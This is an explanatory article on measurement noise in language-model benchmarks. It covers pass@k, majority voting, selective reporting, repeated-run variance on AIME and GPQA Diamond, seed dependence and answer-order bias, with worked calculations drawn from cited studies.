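Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, and counted a program as correct if it passed the problem's tests. Generating exactly k programs and checking them gives a noisy result, so the researchers generated a larger number, n, and counted the c correct ones. For each problem they then calculated

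pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. For the problem solved in five of eight samples, pass@2 is 1 − C(3, 2)/C(8, 2) = 1 − 3/28, or 89.3%. For the problem solved once, it is 1 − 21/28, or 25%. Averaged over the three problems, pass@k rises from 58.3% at k = 1 to 71.4% at k = 2, 83.3% at k = 4 and 100% at k = 8.

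Pass@k cannot fall as k grows, because an extra sample cannot undo an earlier success. If each sample independently solves a problem with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and one more sample adds p(1 − p)^k, which is never negative.

Putting the observed success rate into that last expression gives an estimate that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues' formula is unbiased but can still be noisy when n is no larger than k. If the true success rates in the example were exactly 1, 5/8 and 1/8, the model would fail the third problem in all eight samples about a third of the time, so its expected pass@8 would be 88.5%, compared with the 100% observed in this one set. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

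A high pass@k is useful in practice only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct programs, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample. With 100 samples, at least one program passed for 77.5% of them. When the researchers instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, without running the tests, the chosen program passed for 44.5%. Many attempts therefore help a programmer who has a good set of tests, but not a student who has 100 different answers to an AIME problem and no way to check them.

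On multiple-choice tests, guessing inflates pass@k. A model that guesses at random on GPQA Diamond has an expected avg@8 of 25% and an expected pass@8 of 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. On AIME, random guessing gives a pass@8 of less than 1%. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), which tests a training method, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results. On BBEH, a set of general reasoning tasks, the pass@k curves for the trained and original models cross at k = 4, so which model scores higher depends on k.

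The best temperature also depends on k. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a success.

Some evaluators also report the share of tasks that a model completes correctly on every attempt. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, reports this share over eight attempts alongside pass@8, which it gives as an indication of the most that current models can do. The all-correct score can only stay level or fall as the number of attempts grows, and it matters to a user who needs the same task done correctly every time.

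### Reporting only the best run

Reporting only the best of several complete runs biases the score upward, because it favors runs in which sampling noise raised the score. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5.3 points, as in the earlier 30-problem example, and follow a bell curve, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, or about 7.5 points. A model with an expected score of 50% would typically have a reported score of about 57.5%. The expected excess grows from 3.0 points for the best of two runs to 5.5 for the best of four and 9.4 for the best of 16, whereas an average becomes more accurate as runs are added.

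The excess is smaller on a longer test. For 198 questions, the sampling noise calculated earlier was 2.1 points, so the best of eight runs would be about 3.0 points too high.

The bias comes from choosing runs by their scores. APEX-Accounting averages three of each model's eight attempts at a task for its main ranking, but it picks them by the alphabetical order of their identification codes, which is effectively random and favours no model.

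Evaluators can also select among scores by trying several settings and reporting the best result. For two rival models, Chen and colleagues reported the best result from three temperatures for GPT-Neo and from two for GPT-J, and disclosed this. The best-scoring temperature may really be better, but chance may also have raised its score. An evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the temperature first and then measuring the score on new samples.

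### Measured gaps on AIME 2025

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of combining eight answers per problem on AIME 2025. Its table includes these scores, in percent.

| Model | Average single answer | Majority vote of 8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39.1 | 49.2 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 44.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.9 | 63.8 | 76.7 |
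| QwQ-32B | 70.0 | 78.3 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 87.1 | 88.3 | 96.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.3 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 100.0 |

Voting added between 6 and 10 points for the four weaker models and about one point for the three stronger ones. One point is less than a third of a problem, so the stronger models' gains could easily be noise. Pass@8 exceeded the average by much more, from 4.4 points for gpt-oss-120b to 27.6 for the smallest model.

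Comparing one model's pass@8 score with another's single-answer score can reverse their ranking. The 7B model's pass@8 score is 10.8 points above the 32B model's single-answer score, even though the 7B model is at least 10 points behind when both are scored the same way. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b have the same pass@8 score, although their single-answer scores are 5.2 points apart.

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) explains that the difference between pass@k and a majority vote measures how often a correct answer is present but loses the vote. For the Llama-70B model this difference is 20 points, or six problems. Wu and colleagues recovered part of it by using a second model to check each solution and weight its vote, which raised the score from 50.0% to 57.8%. They also report a "Best-of-8" score, in which the checking model picks one answer per problem. Despite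 the name, the checker can pick a wrong answer when another of the eight is correct, because it does not have the answer key.

### The Grok 3 chart

A public dispute over such a comparison began after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 in February 2025. The company's announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, an exam that was then only a week old, and labelled the score cons@64, meaning a majority vote over 64 answers.

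xAI presented the result as better than that of OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* sets out the figures behind the argument. The 86.6% for o3-mini came from MathArena and measured single answers.

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
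| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |

On single answers, o3-mini scored higher than xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini. Grok 3 mini scored higher than Grok 3 on single answers but lower on majority votes.

Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of having incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and wrote that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used." LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) quotes both posts and adds that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts comparing its own models.

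Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had put both kinds of score on one chart. However, according to Data Phoenix, OpenAI had used the majority-vote score for its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini did better even with a single answer. That mismatch put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage, whereas the one on xAI's chart favoured Grok. xAI did label its scores and publish the single-answer results, so readers could make the fairer comparison themselves.

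The single-answer figures are weaker evidence for Power's claim than they may appear. MathArena usually averages four runs, which would give o3-mini's score a 95% error bar of about ±5.2 points if its sampling noise was about 5.3 points per run. Its 4.6-point lead over Grok 3 mini falls within that range, but its 9.3-point lead over Grok 3 does not. The scores also came from different evaluators, who may have used different settings.

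Other participants argued that comparing models on either score is fair only if the models use similar amounts of computation. A majority vote over 64 answers takes about 64 times as much computation as one answer from the same model, but a single answer at high reasoning effort can also use far more than one at low effort. One commentator quoted by LatestLY thought that Grok looked good on the chart and that the computation behind o3-mini's single-answer score deserved more scrutiny.

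## Repeated-run experiments on AIME and other small mathematics sets

If answers are independent, sampling noise on a 30-problem test can reach 9.1 points in one run, and averaging multiple runs divides it by the square root of the number of runs. Several research groups have tested small models dozens of times on the same problems, so both predictions can be checked.

### Twenty runs of nine models

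Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine open reasoning models 20 times each, with a different random seed each time. Six models had 1.5 billion parameters and three had 7 billion. The tests were AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, which has 40 problems from the contests that lead up to AIME. Every run used a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9 and an output cap of 32,768 tokens.

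The researchers describe the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is too large for independent runs, because even a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of only 9.1 points on AIME and 7.9 on AMC. A standard deviation estimated from 20 runs is typically off by about 16%, which is far too little to turn 9.1 into 15.

The 15 points are more likely the gap between the best and worst runs. The chart's caption gives variation of up to 15% on AIME 2024 and 13% on AMC 2023, and the introduction mentions "double-digit performance swings". The best of 20 runs is usually about 3.7 standard deviations above the worst, so a 15-point gap would imply a standard deviation of about 4 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method, also treats the figure as a spread between seeds.

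The paper's results table, which gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs for 33 models, fits this reading. On AIME 2024, the median standard deviation is 3.9 points and the largest is 8.9. Models that solve almost nothing lower the median because their scores have little room to vary; one scored zero in all ten runs. Standard deviations range from 3.3 to 7.7 points and average about 5.5 for the 12 models in the two groups built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of small models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning text from its large model R1.

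Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. When they averaged between one and ten runs on AIME 2024, the results varied greatly with one run, still varied a lot with two, and were much steadier with ten. The noise falls smoothly as runs are added, so ten is not a threshold. If a single run has a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% error bar of ±3.4, or about one AIME problem. The error bar on the difference between two such averages is ±4.8, so ten runs cannot reliably separate two models that are one problem apart.

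### Sixty-four runs on AIME

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, published the score of every run, so readers can calculate the noise. They ran four DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models 64 times each on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a cap of about 32,000 tokens. The table gives the average, lowest and highest scores, and the standard deviation calculated from the 64 scores.

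| Test and model size | Average | Lowest run | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 1.5B | 31.2 | 20.0 | 43.3 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2024, 7B | 54.4 | 36.7 | 70.0 | 6.6 |
| AIME 2024, 14B | 69.2 | 56.7 | 80.0 | 5.2 |
| AIME 2024, 32B | 71.8 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 5.3 |
| AIME 2025, 1.5B | 23.7 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 5.1 |
| AIME 2025, 7B | 40.0 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025, 14B | 52.0 | 33.3 | 63.3 | 5.3 |
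| AIME 2025, 32B | 56.6 | 43.3 | 70.0 | 5.8 |

All eight standard deviations are between 5 and 7 points, well under the theoretical limit, but the ranges are much wider. Across runs, the 32B model solved between 18 and 25 of the AIME 2024 problems, and the 7B model solved between 11 and 21.

Comparing two models on a single run each can put them in the wrong order. On AIME 2024, the 32B model averages 2.6 points higher than the 14B model. If an evaluator picked one of each model's 64 runs at random, the 14B model would score higher 29% of the time and tie 17% of the time.

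Zhu and colleagues treated the average of all 64 runs as nearly the true value and measured how far averages over fewer runs differed from it. After 32 runs, the eight averages in the table were within 1.1 points of their final values. This comparison slightly understates the error in the 32-run averages, because the same runs make up half of the 64. With a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the standard error is about 1.0 point after 32 runs and 0.7 after 64. Ten runs can still give a misleading average. The 1.5B model averaged 28.3% over its first ten runs on AIME 2024 and 31.2% over all 64.

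The researchers also propose a way to choose the number of runs. The evaluator picks a margin of error, e, and a confidence level, estimates the standard deviation, s, from a first batch of runs, and calculates

number of runs = (z × s/e)²,

where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. If the answer is larger than the number already done, the evaluator adds runs and recalculates. For a margin of one point at 90% confidence, the four models needed between 73 and 116 runs on AIME 2024 and between 69 and 94 on AIME 2025. The common choices of 16, 32 and 64 all fall short of that. The margin covers sampling noise only.

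### Why repeats must be independent

Averaging removes noise only if the repeated runs use different random draws. To test what happens when they don't, Zhu and colleagues chose 16 seeds at random and ran every model 16 times with each one.

Repeated runs of the small models mostly gave the same results. Across the 16 seeds and three tests (the third was GPQA Diamond), the 1.5B model's average stopped changing after one run in 37 of 48 cases and after two runs in the other 11. Its 16-run averages on AIME 2024 ranged from 18.3% to 36.7% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the 16 runs for each seed had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 1.5 points, so each set of 16 was only about as informative as one or two runs.

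The 14B model's runs were less alike, and its average usually kept changing until the sixteenth run. Its averages on AIME 2024 still ranged from 58.1% to 76.2% across seeds, whereas 16 averages of independent runs would typically span about 5 points, so the runs still had much in common. The 7B model averaged 65.0% with its best seed, which was higher than the 14B model's average with its worst.

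A short formula covers these cases. If single runs have variance V and any two runs have correlation ρ, then

variance of an average of k runs = V × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

When ρ is 0 this is the usual V/k, and when ρ is 1 it is V, so repeating runs doesn't help. Even at ρ = 0.1, 16 runs give only as much precision as 6.4 independent runs, and no number of runs gives more precision than ten independent runs would.

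Shared draws may also have affected another result in the same paper. Zhu and colleagues repeated their 64-run evaluations under identical settings to see how closely the averages would agree. For the four models above, the two averages differed by between 0.0 and 1.4 points on the AIME tests. Of all 20 models in the study, 18 had a difference of exactly 0.0 on AIME 2024, and 15 did on AIME 2025. Independent 64-run averages typically differ by a little under a point and match to one decimal place only about 4% of the time. The researchers had left the choice of seed to the software and expected fresh draws, but the second evaluation probably reproduced many of the first one's answers, so the close agreement is weak evidence of precision.

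Other figures in the paper are more believable. To apply their rule for choosing the number of runs, Zhu and colleagues calculated averages that differ from the 64-run averages on AIME by up to 2.7 points, and typically by about 1.3.

This affects how to read their other experiments, which used the near-zero differences as a baseline. Splitting a model across two graphics processors (GPUs) instead of running it on one changed scores by less than 2 points. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it also changed scores by less than 2 points for the main four models. Many of these changes exceeded the baseline, but most could have come from chance variation between independent repeats. A change of 3.9 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, appeared when the 32B model received another published version of the AIME 2025 problems that handled the code for drawing diagrams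 differently.

Scores can also vary more between seeds than independent sampling would predict, if something affects many answers in a run at once. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, one small model averaged 12.0% on the 500 problems of MATH500, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three runs. With independent sampling, the standard deviation at that score would be at most 1.5 points. Three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, but chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large.

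### What repeats on one machine miss

Running a model 64 times on one machine measures its performance only on that machine with those settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the hardware, running the same models on five computing clusters with different types of GPU and amounts of memory. On AIME 2024, the average score varied by up to 8 points for OpenRS, a 1.5B model, and by up to 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B.

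They also varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 with top-p fixed at 0.9, and then varied top-p in the same way with the temperature fixed at 0.8. Across nine models and three tests, scores changed by up to 15 points with temperature and up to 8 points with top-p.

Some of this variation is sampling noise, because each AIME average came from only ten runs. The table's last column shows how far apart such averages would typically be if the change of conditions had no effect, assuming a standard deviation of 5.5 points per run.

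| What changed | Number of averages compared | Largest range found | Typical range from sampling noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | 5 | 8 points | 4.0 points |
| Temperature | 11 | 15 points | 5.5 points |
| Top-p | 11 | 8 points | 5.5 points |

The temperature effect is much too large to be noise. The top-p result is borderline, especially because it is the largest of many comparisons. Sampling noise alone would produce a range above 6.7 points among five clusters about one time in 20, so the 8-point range probably includes a real difference, but the other model's 6-point range may not.

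Different GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round the results differently. The resulting tiny change in a probability can be enough to change the reply. If this is the only effect, switching clusters is like switching seeds, and the differences average out. A lasting difference between clusters would require something that consistently raises or lowers scores on one of them, and more runs on the first cluster alone could not reveal it.

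Temperature changes the expected score. The researchers found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores, while higher top-p values generally improved accuracy without adding instability. They advise tuning both settings for each model and keeping them fixed across tests. This treats every model fairly, but a model's score at its best temperature may not match the accuracy users get at the default temperature.

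The choice of evaluation software mattered less. Over three runs on each of two popular packages, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 26.6% on both, while S1.1-7B averaged 22.2% on one and 17.7% on the other. The 4.5-point gap is not clear evidence of a difference between the packages, because with three runs on each its standard error is about 2.6 points.

### Variation at temperature 0

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested whether setting the temperature to 0 makes repeated runs unnecessary. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model accessed over the internet, with three strategies that call the model many times per problem, for example to explore several partial solutions and keep the most promising. The tasks were an arithmetic puzzle, college science problems and writing sonnets.

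The researchers compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. In two of the nine combinations of strategy and task, every run got the same score, so they couldn't be used to compare variation. In the other seven, the middle half of the scores was spread about as widely at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more widely.

One likely cause is that the provider's servers process many users' requests together and may group them differently each time. The strategies also make random choices that the temperature does not control. Small differences have more chances to grow in a process with many steps. The experiment shows that temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable scores, but it does not measure how much a single answer to an AIME problem would vary.

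The full study covers ten strategies, 12 models and six tasks, with 30 runs for most combinations. On a question-answering task, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best of the four models compared beat its nearest rival in 88%. The median width of the 95% interval for a model's score fell from about 5 points with three runs to 3.2 with ten and 1.9 with 30. The drop from ten runs to 30 matches the square-root rule, which predicts that tripling the number of runs should narrow an interval by a factor of 1.7.

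These repeats also seem to have been close to independent. When Potatmitis and colleagues compared models, shifts that moved a whole run up or down accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in individual results.

In one experiment that separates bias from noise, the researchers rewrote unclear prompts and corrected the programs that extract answers from replies. The average score rose by between 4 and 21 points for all ten strategies, but the intervals were about as wide as before. Higher reasoning effort used more tokens but did not reduce the variation in three models that the researchers tested. Larger models varied less than smaller ones from the same family.

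### How repeats change a ranking

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked how many runs a small research team needs. They tested eight models, including Grok-4, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, on 105 mathematics problems. They gave the problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and ran each of these four conditions three times. An earlier version of the test had capped answers at 2,500 tokens, but the researchers removed the cap because some newer models could not answer within it.

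The three runs of each condition gave 12 single-run rankings, and ten of these ordered at least one pair of models differently from the ranking based on all three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals. The rankings were more stable than the count of ten suggests, because eight models form 28 pairs and one swap between models with nearly equal scores is enough to count. None of the statistically significant differences in the study disappeared or reversed when the researchers used one run instead of three. The three-run ranking is also an imperfect standard, since it contains noise and includes the run being tested against it.

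The study's precision figures are harder to accept. The average standard error fell from 2.88 points with one run to 2.73 with three, a drop of 5%. The researchers say this roughly follows the square-root rule, but under that rule three runs would cut sampling noise by 42%, to about 1.7 points. A drop of only 5% would make sense if the error bar consisted mostly of question noise, but they say they calculated it from the differences between runs. The study is therefore better evidence about rankings than about how much repetition improves precision.

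Stronger models were more consistent across runs. GPT-4o and its smaller version changed their answers on about 35% of the problems, compared with about 10% for Grok-4.

### Measurements from 2026

In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) tested a new training method on OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. They took 32 samples per AIME problem at a temperature of 0.6, with a cap of 16,384 tokens, and found a sampling standard error of 0.8 to 1.2 points. This implies a standard deviation of 4.5 to 6.8 points for a single run, close to the values for the models that Zhu and colleagues tested a year earlier.

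The new method scored 44.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.8% for ordinary training, and 34.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 33.2%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is at most 1.7 points, so the 4.7-point gain on AIME 2024 is well outside sampling noise, but the 0.9-point gain on AIME 2025 could be noise. These calculations don't show how many answers the cap cut off, or whether training the model again would give the same gain.

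*HintMR* (2026) tested whether hints help a small model solve AIME problems, using eight runs per condition, and concluded that performance was stable because standard errors were at most 1.6 points. However, a standard error can also be small because the model consistently fails. In two of the four conditions on AIME 2025, the model scored zero in all eight runs, so these conditions had a standard error of zero and appeared the most stable.

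Researchers have also run frontier models repeatedly on tests outside mathematics. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests object counting in images, includes three repeats for each of 18 combinations of model and condition. GPT-6 Astra varied least and Kimi K3 most in every condition. *GateTruth* (2026) reports three runs of three Anthropic models on 60 hardware-design tasks, with a cap of 16,384 tokens. The standard deviation on its 100-point scale was 1.9 points for Opus, 2.5 for Sonnet and 0.7 for Haiku.

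Three runs give only a rough estimate of any one model's noise. If scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 1.9 points is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 1 to 12. *DecoyCount* therefore pooled the variances of all 18 combinations, which gave a standard deviation of 0.70 points that is probably within about a quarter of the true average. From this it calculated that two single runs must differ by about 1.9 points to count as different. That threshold is too strict for a steady model such as GPT-6 Astra and too lenient for a noisy one such as Kimi K3, which the paper says should never be judged on a single run.

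### Noise near the ceiling

Sampling noise shrinks as scores approach 100%. For a model with an expected score of 97% on 30 problems, the standard deviation of a single run is at most √(0.97 × 0.03/30), or 3.1 points, about a third of the maximum for an expected score of 50%. But the gaps between models also shrink, and the difference between 97% and 100% is less than one problem.

Suppose one model has a 97% chance of solving each problem in a 30-problem set and another has a 99% chance. In a single run, the first solves all 30 problems 40% of the time and the second 74% of the time. If each model is run once, they tie 39% of the time and the weaker model scores higher 12% of the time. An evaluator would need about 13 runs of each model before the 2-point gap exceeded the 95% error bar, and about 63 runs of each if the models' chances were 97% and 98%.

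The usual error bars are also not valid for scores this close to 100%. For a single run of the 97% model, the standard 95% interval would extend from 91% to 103%. Such scores do not follow a bell curve, because they have much more room to fall than to rise.

In practice, a strong model's errors are likely to fall on a few hard problems. If it always solves 29 problems and solves the last one 10% of the time, its expected score is still 97%, but the sampling noise is only 1.0 point. Fewer runs are therefore needed to measure the score precisely. However, those runs only measure how often the model solves that one problem, which is weak evidence about its general mathematical ability. The question noise is still about 3 points.

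A high score with little sampling noise may also come from memorised answers. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of reasoning effort in commercial models, describes two AIME 2025 problems that Anthropic's Sonnet answered correctly at low effort using about 10 tokens each, too few to contain any hidden reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in AIME 2026, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. The researchers chose AIME 2026 to reduce the risk of memorised answers, but they do not treat the difference in tokens as proof that its problems were new to the model.

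## Repeated-run experiments on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has more than six times as many questions as one year's AIME, but a single run is still too noisy to separate similar models. For a model that scores about 50%, sampling noise can reach 3.6 points, which gives a 95% error bar of ±7 points. Guessing and the order of the options also complicate multiple-choice scores.

### Sixty-four runs

Zhu and colleagues ran the four DeepSeek models from their AIME experiments 64 times each on GPQA Diamond, with the same settings. The table gives the results in percent, with standard deviations in percentage points calculated from the individual runs.

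| Model size | Average | Lowest run | Highest run | Standard deviation | Standard deviation on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 40.3 | 34.3 | 48.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 7B | 54.7 | 47.0 | 63.6 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 14B | 61.3 | 55.6 | 65.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 32B | 67.4 | 61.1 | 75.8 | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The 32B model answered 121 questions correctly in its worst run and 150 in its best. Even so, if each model were run once, the 14B model would outscore the 32B model only about 3% of the time, compared with 29% on AIME 2024. Scores vary less between runs on GPQA Diamond, and the gap between the two models' averages is larger.

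GPQA Diamond has more questions than AIME, so its standard deviations would be 2.6 times smaller if individual answers were equally unpredictable on both tests. They are only 1.9 to 2.4 times smaller, and guessing is a likely reason. A model almost always fails an AIME problem it cannot solve, which adds almost no noise, but a guess on a GPQA question is right a quarter of the time and has a variance of 0.19, close to the maximum of 0.25. A model that guessed on all 198 questions would have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, the same as the 1.5B model's.

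Guessing also shrinks the score differences between models. If a model solves a share q of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is q + (1 − q)/4. Solving another 10% of the questions raises the expected score by only 7.5 points.

After four runs, the averages differed from the 64-run averages by 1.2 to 2.4 points, after eight runs by 0.2 to 1.0, and after 16 by at most 0.2. The close match after 16 runs is partly luck, since the standard error is 0.6 to 0.8 points. As on AIME, the repeats need different random draws. When Zhu and colleagues reused one seed for all 16 runs, the 1.5B model's average ranged from 36.1% to 46.0% depending on the seed. With independent runs, the averages would typically span about 3 points.

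### The value of repeats here and on AIME

Zhu and colleagues calculated that the four models needed between 14 and 28 runs on GPQA Diamond for a margin of one point at 90% confidence, compared with 73 to 116 on AIME 2024. However, each GPQA Diamond run contains 198 answers, so the 32B model needed more answers on GPQA Diamond (2,772) than on AIME 2024 (2,280), as did the 1.5B model (5,148 and 2,790).

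GPQA answers tend to be shorter than AIME answers, which offsets some of this cost. In Vals AI's tables, GPT-5 used about 8,200 tokens per question on GPQA Diamond, a fifth fewer than on AIME. Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking used about 10,500, two fifths fewer than on AIME.

GPQA Diamond's larger advantage is its lower question noise, which repeated runs cannot remove. Subtracting the measured sampling variance from the total variance of a single run gives an estimate of the question noise. The next table gives the total noise and the question noise, in points.

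| Model size | GPQA Diamond, one run | GPQA Diamond, unlimited runs | AIME 2024, one run | AIME 2024, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3.5 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 7B | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| 14B | 3.5 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| 32B | 3.3 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 6.3 |

One run of GPQA Diamond estimates ability on similar questions more precisely than any number of runs of AIME 2024. Repeated runs also remove at least as large a share of the noise on GPQA Diamond as on AIME 2024. For the two smaller models, they can remove more than half of it, although these estimates are rough because they are differences between similar numbers. A model that often guesses has much the same chance of success on every question, so most of its noise comes from randomness in sampling its answers.

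Repeating a test on the same model does not show how much its score would change if the developers trained it again. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested a training method in which several models score the answers. They trained each version of a small model five times with different seeds and averaged the GPQA Diamond scores. They used half of the questions to choose settings and the other 99 for the final test. The best version with several scoring models scored 41.2% and the best with a single scoring model scored 40.6%, a difference of less than one question.

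### The order of the options

The correct answer was option A in all these runs. GPQA's data file lists the correct answer before the three wrong ones, and Zhu and colleagues found that some evaluation packages keep that order by default. They used this order as their control and compared it with other arrangements for 20 models.

In one set of tests, the correct answer stayed at the top of the list but the letters were in an unusual order, such as B, A, C, D, so its letter was B, C or D. This shifted scores by 5.0 to 16.0 points, with a median of about 9. In another set, the letters kept their normal order and the correct answer moved to B, C or D. This shifted scores by 1.1 to 12.4 points, with a median of about 6, and by more than 5 points for 12 of the 20 models. The difference between two 64-run averages has a standard error of about half a point, so sampling noise cannot explain shifts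 this large.

The letters seem to matter as well as the position. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models, describes earlier research that identified option labels as a main cause of such preferences. But a list lettered B, A, C, D may confuse a model because it is unusual, so the second set of tests is closer to ordinary evaluations. In those tests, the median shift was about 9 points for the ten smallest models and about 4 for the ten larger ones.

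Most models also scored lower when the correct answer appeared in a random position. Zhu and colleagues suggest that random order may make a model's choices less stable. A simpler explanation is that the control scores were too high. If a model does best when the answer is at A, its average over all four positions must be lower than its score at A.

DeepSeek's published results fit this explanation. In order of model size, the four control averages were 6.5, 5.6, 2.2 and 5.3 points above the scores DeepSeek published for the same models. On AIME 2024, which has no answer options to arrange, the two sets of scores differed by at most 2.3 points. Other settings could also have differed, so position may not account for the whole gap.

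The stored order can also affect tests of people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw the GPQA options in that order and chose the first one 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other tests with shuffled options. The paper attributes the difference to a preference for the first position. But the first option was always correct on GPQA, so 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy, and their knowledge could explain some or all of the difference.

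Evidence on stronger models is mixed. *Bits or permutations?* describes a study in which Tamba tried every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where their accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors for a bias to show. Zhu and colleagues found large shifts in models that scored around 40%, so the lower limit does not hold everywhere.

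*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam and found no systematic position bias. Shuffling the answer options changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions for leading models and on 25% to 30% for small ones, with about as many gains as losses. Some of these changes would probably have happened without shuffling.

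### Shuffling in every repeat

An evaluator can keep the correct answer at A, shuffle the options once and reuse that order, or reshuffle them for every repeat. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly when the answer is at A and 60% when it is anywhere else. If the answer is always at A, the model scores 70% however many times the evaluator repeats the test, even though its average over the four positions is 62.5%.

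Shuffling once removes most of this bias. About 50 of the 198 correct answers will land at A, typically give or take six, and a difference of six moves the score by only 0.3 points. But a shuffle can also make particular questions easier or harder, for example by placing a tempting wrong answer just before the right one. If the chance of success on a question typically varied by 20 points from one order to another, a single shuffle would leave an error of about 1.4 points in the score. Repeats in the same order would reproduce that error. Averaging over 16 fresh shuffles would reduce it to about 0.4 points.

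Reshuffling the answer options for each run turns the effect of order into noise that averaging can reduce. An evaluator can remove the effect of the correct answer's position completely by placing that answer at A, B, C and D in turn over four repeats. Neither method removes an error that occurs in every order.

In March 2024, four months after GPQA's release, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reported "very high variance" on GPQA when the model reasoned at a temperature of 1. The company therefore averaged ten runs of the Diamond set, putting the answer options in a new random order for each run. Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 53.3% with five. The 95% error bar on the difference between two such averages could be as wide as ±3.1 points, so the 2.9-point gain may be noise.

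Anthropic also measured a majority vote over 32 answers, which raised the score to 59.5%. It averaged ten of these votes too, because their scores ranged from the mid-to-high 50s to the low 60s.

Other evaluators repeat the questions without reshuffling the answer options. *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*, code posted by the programmer tadamcz, shuffles the options when it loads the questions, then asks each question 16 times, apparently with the options in the same order. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, which covers the company's tests of compressed models, describes a similar method with five responses to each question. The software derives the order from the text of the question, so every model sees the same one. This makes the test easier to reproduce, but a model that happens to do well with that order keeps the advantage in every repeat.

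### Prompts and temperatures

Epoch AI compared four popular packages that run GPQA Diamond and found that each worded the prompt differently, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When it tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between these scores, given the small number of questions, and saw similar variation when it repeated runs with the same settings.

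Prompts and temperatures could still affect scores despite this result. Miller recommends calculating what a test can detect, which here depends on the number of runs per setting. Epoch AI does not state that number. The table gives the smallest gap between two settings, in points, that would be significant at the 5% level. It assumes sampling noise of 2.2 points per run, as for the two larger DeepSeek models, and an average score of 77%.

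| Runs per setting | Sampling noise only | Question noise included, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
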